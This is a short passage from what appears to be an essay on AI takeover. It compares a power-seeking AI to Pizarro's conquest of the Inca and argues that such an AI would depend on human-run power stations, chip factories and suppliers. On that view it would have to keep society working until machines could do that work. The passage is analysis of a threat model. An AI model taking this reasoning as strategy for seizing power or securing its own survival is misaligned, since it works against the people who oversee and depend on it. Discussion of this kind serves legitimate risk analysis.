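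An AI that took power would also have to meet its own needs. Pizarro's men could live on maize and llamas whether or not the Inca state survived. Today's AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and the thousands of firms that supply them, and people still run nearly all of these. Until machines could do that work, an AI that destroyed the economy would also destroy itself, so it would have to keep an extremely complicated society working. That would take some of the foresight that a conqueror doesn't need.
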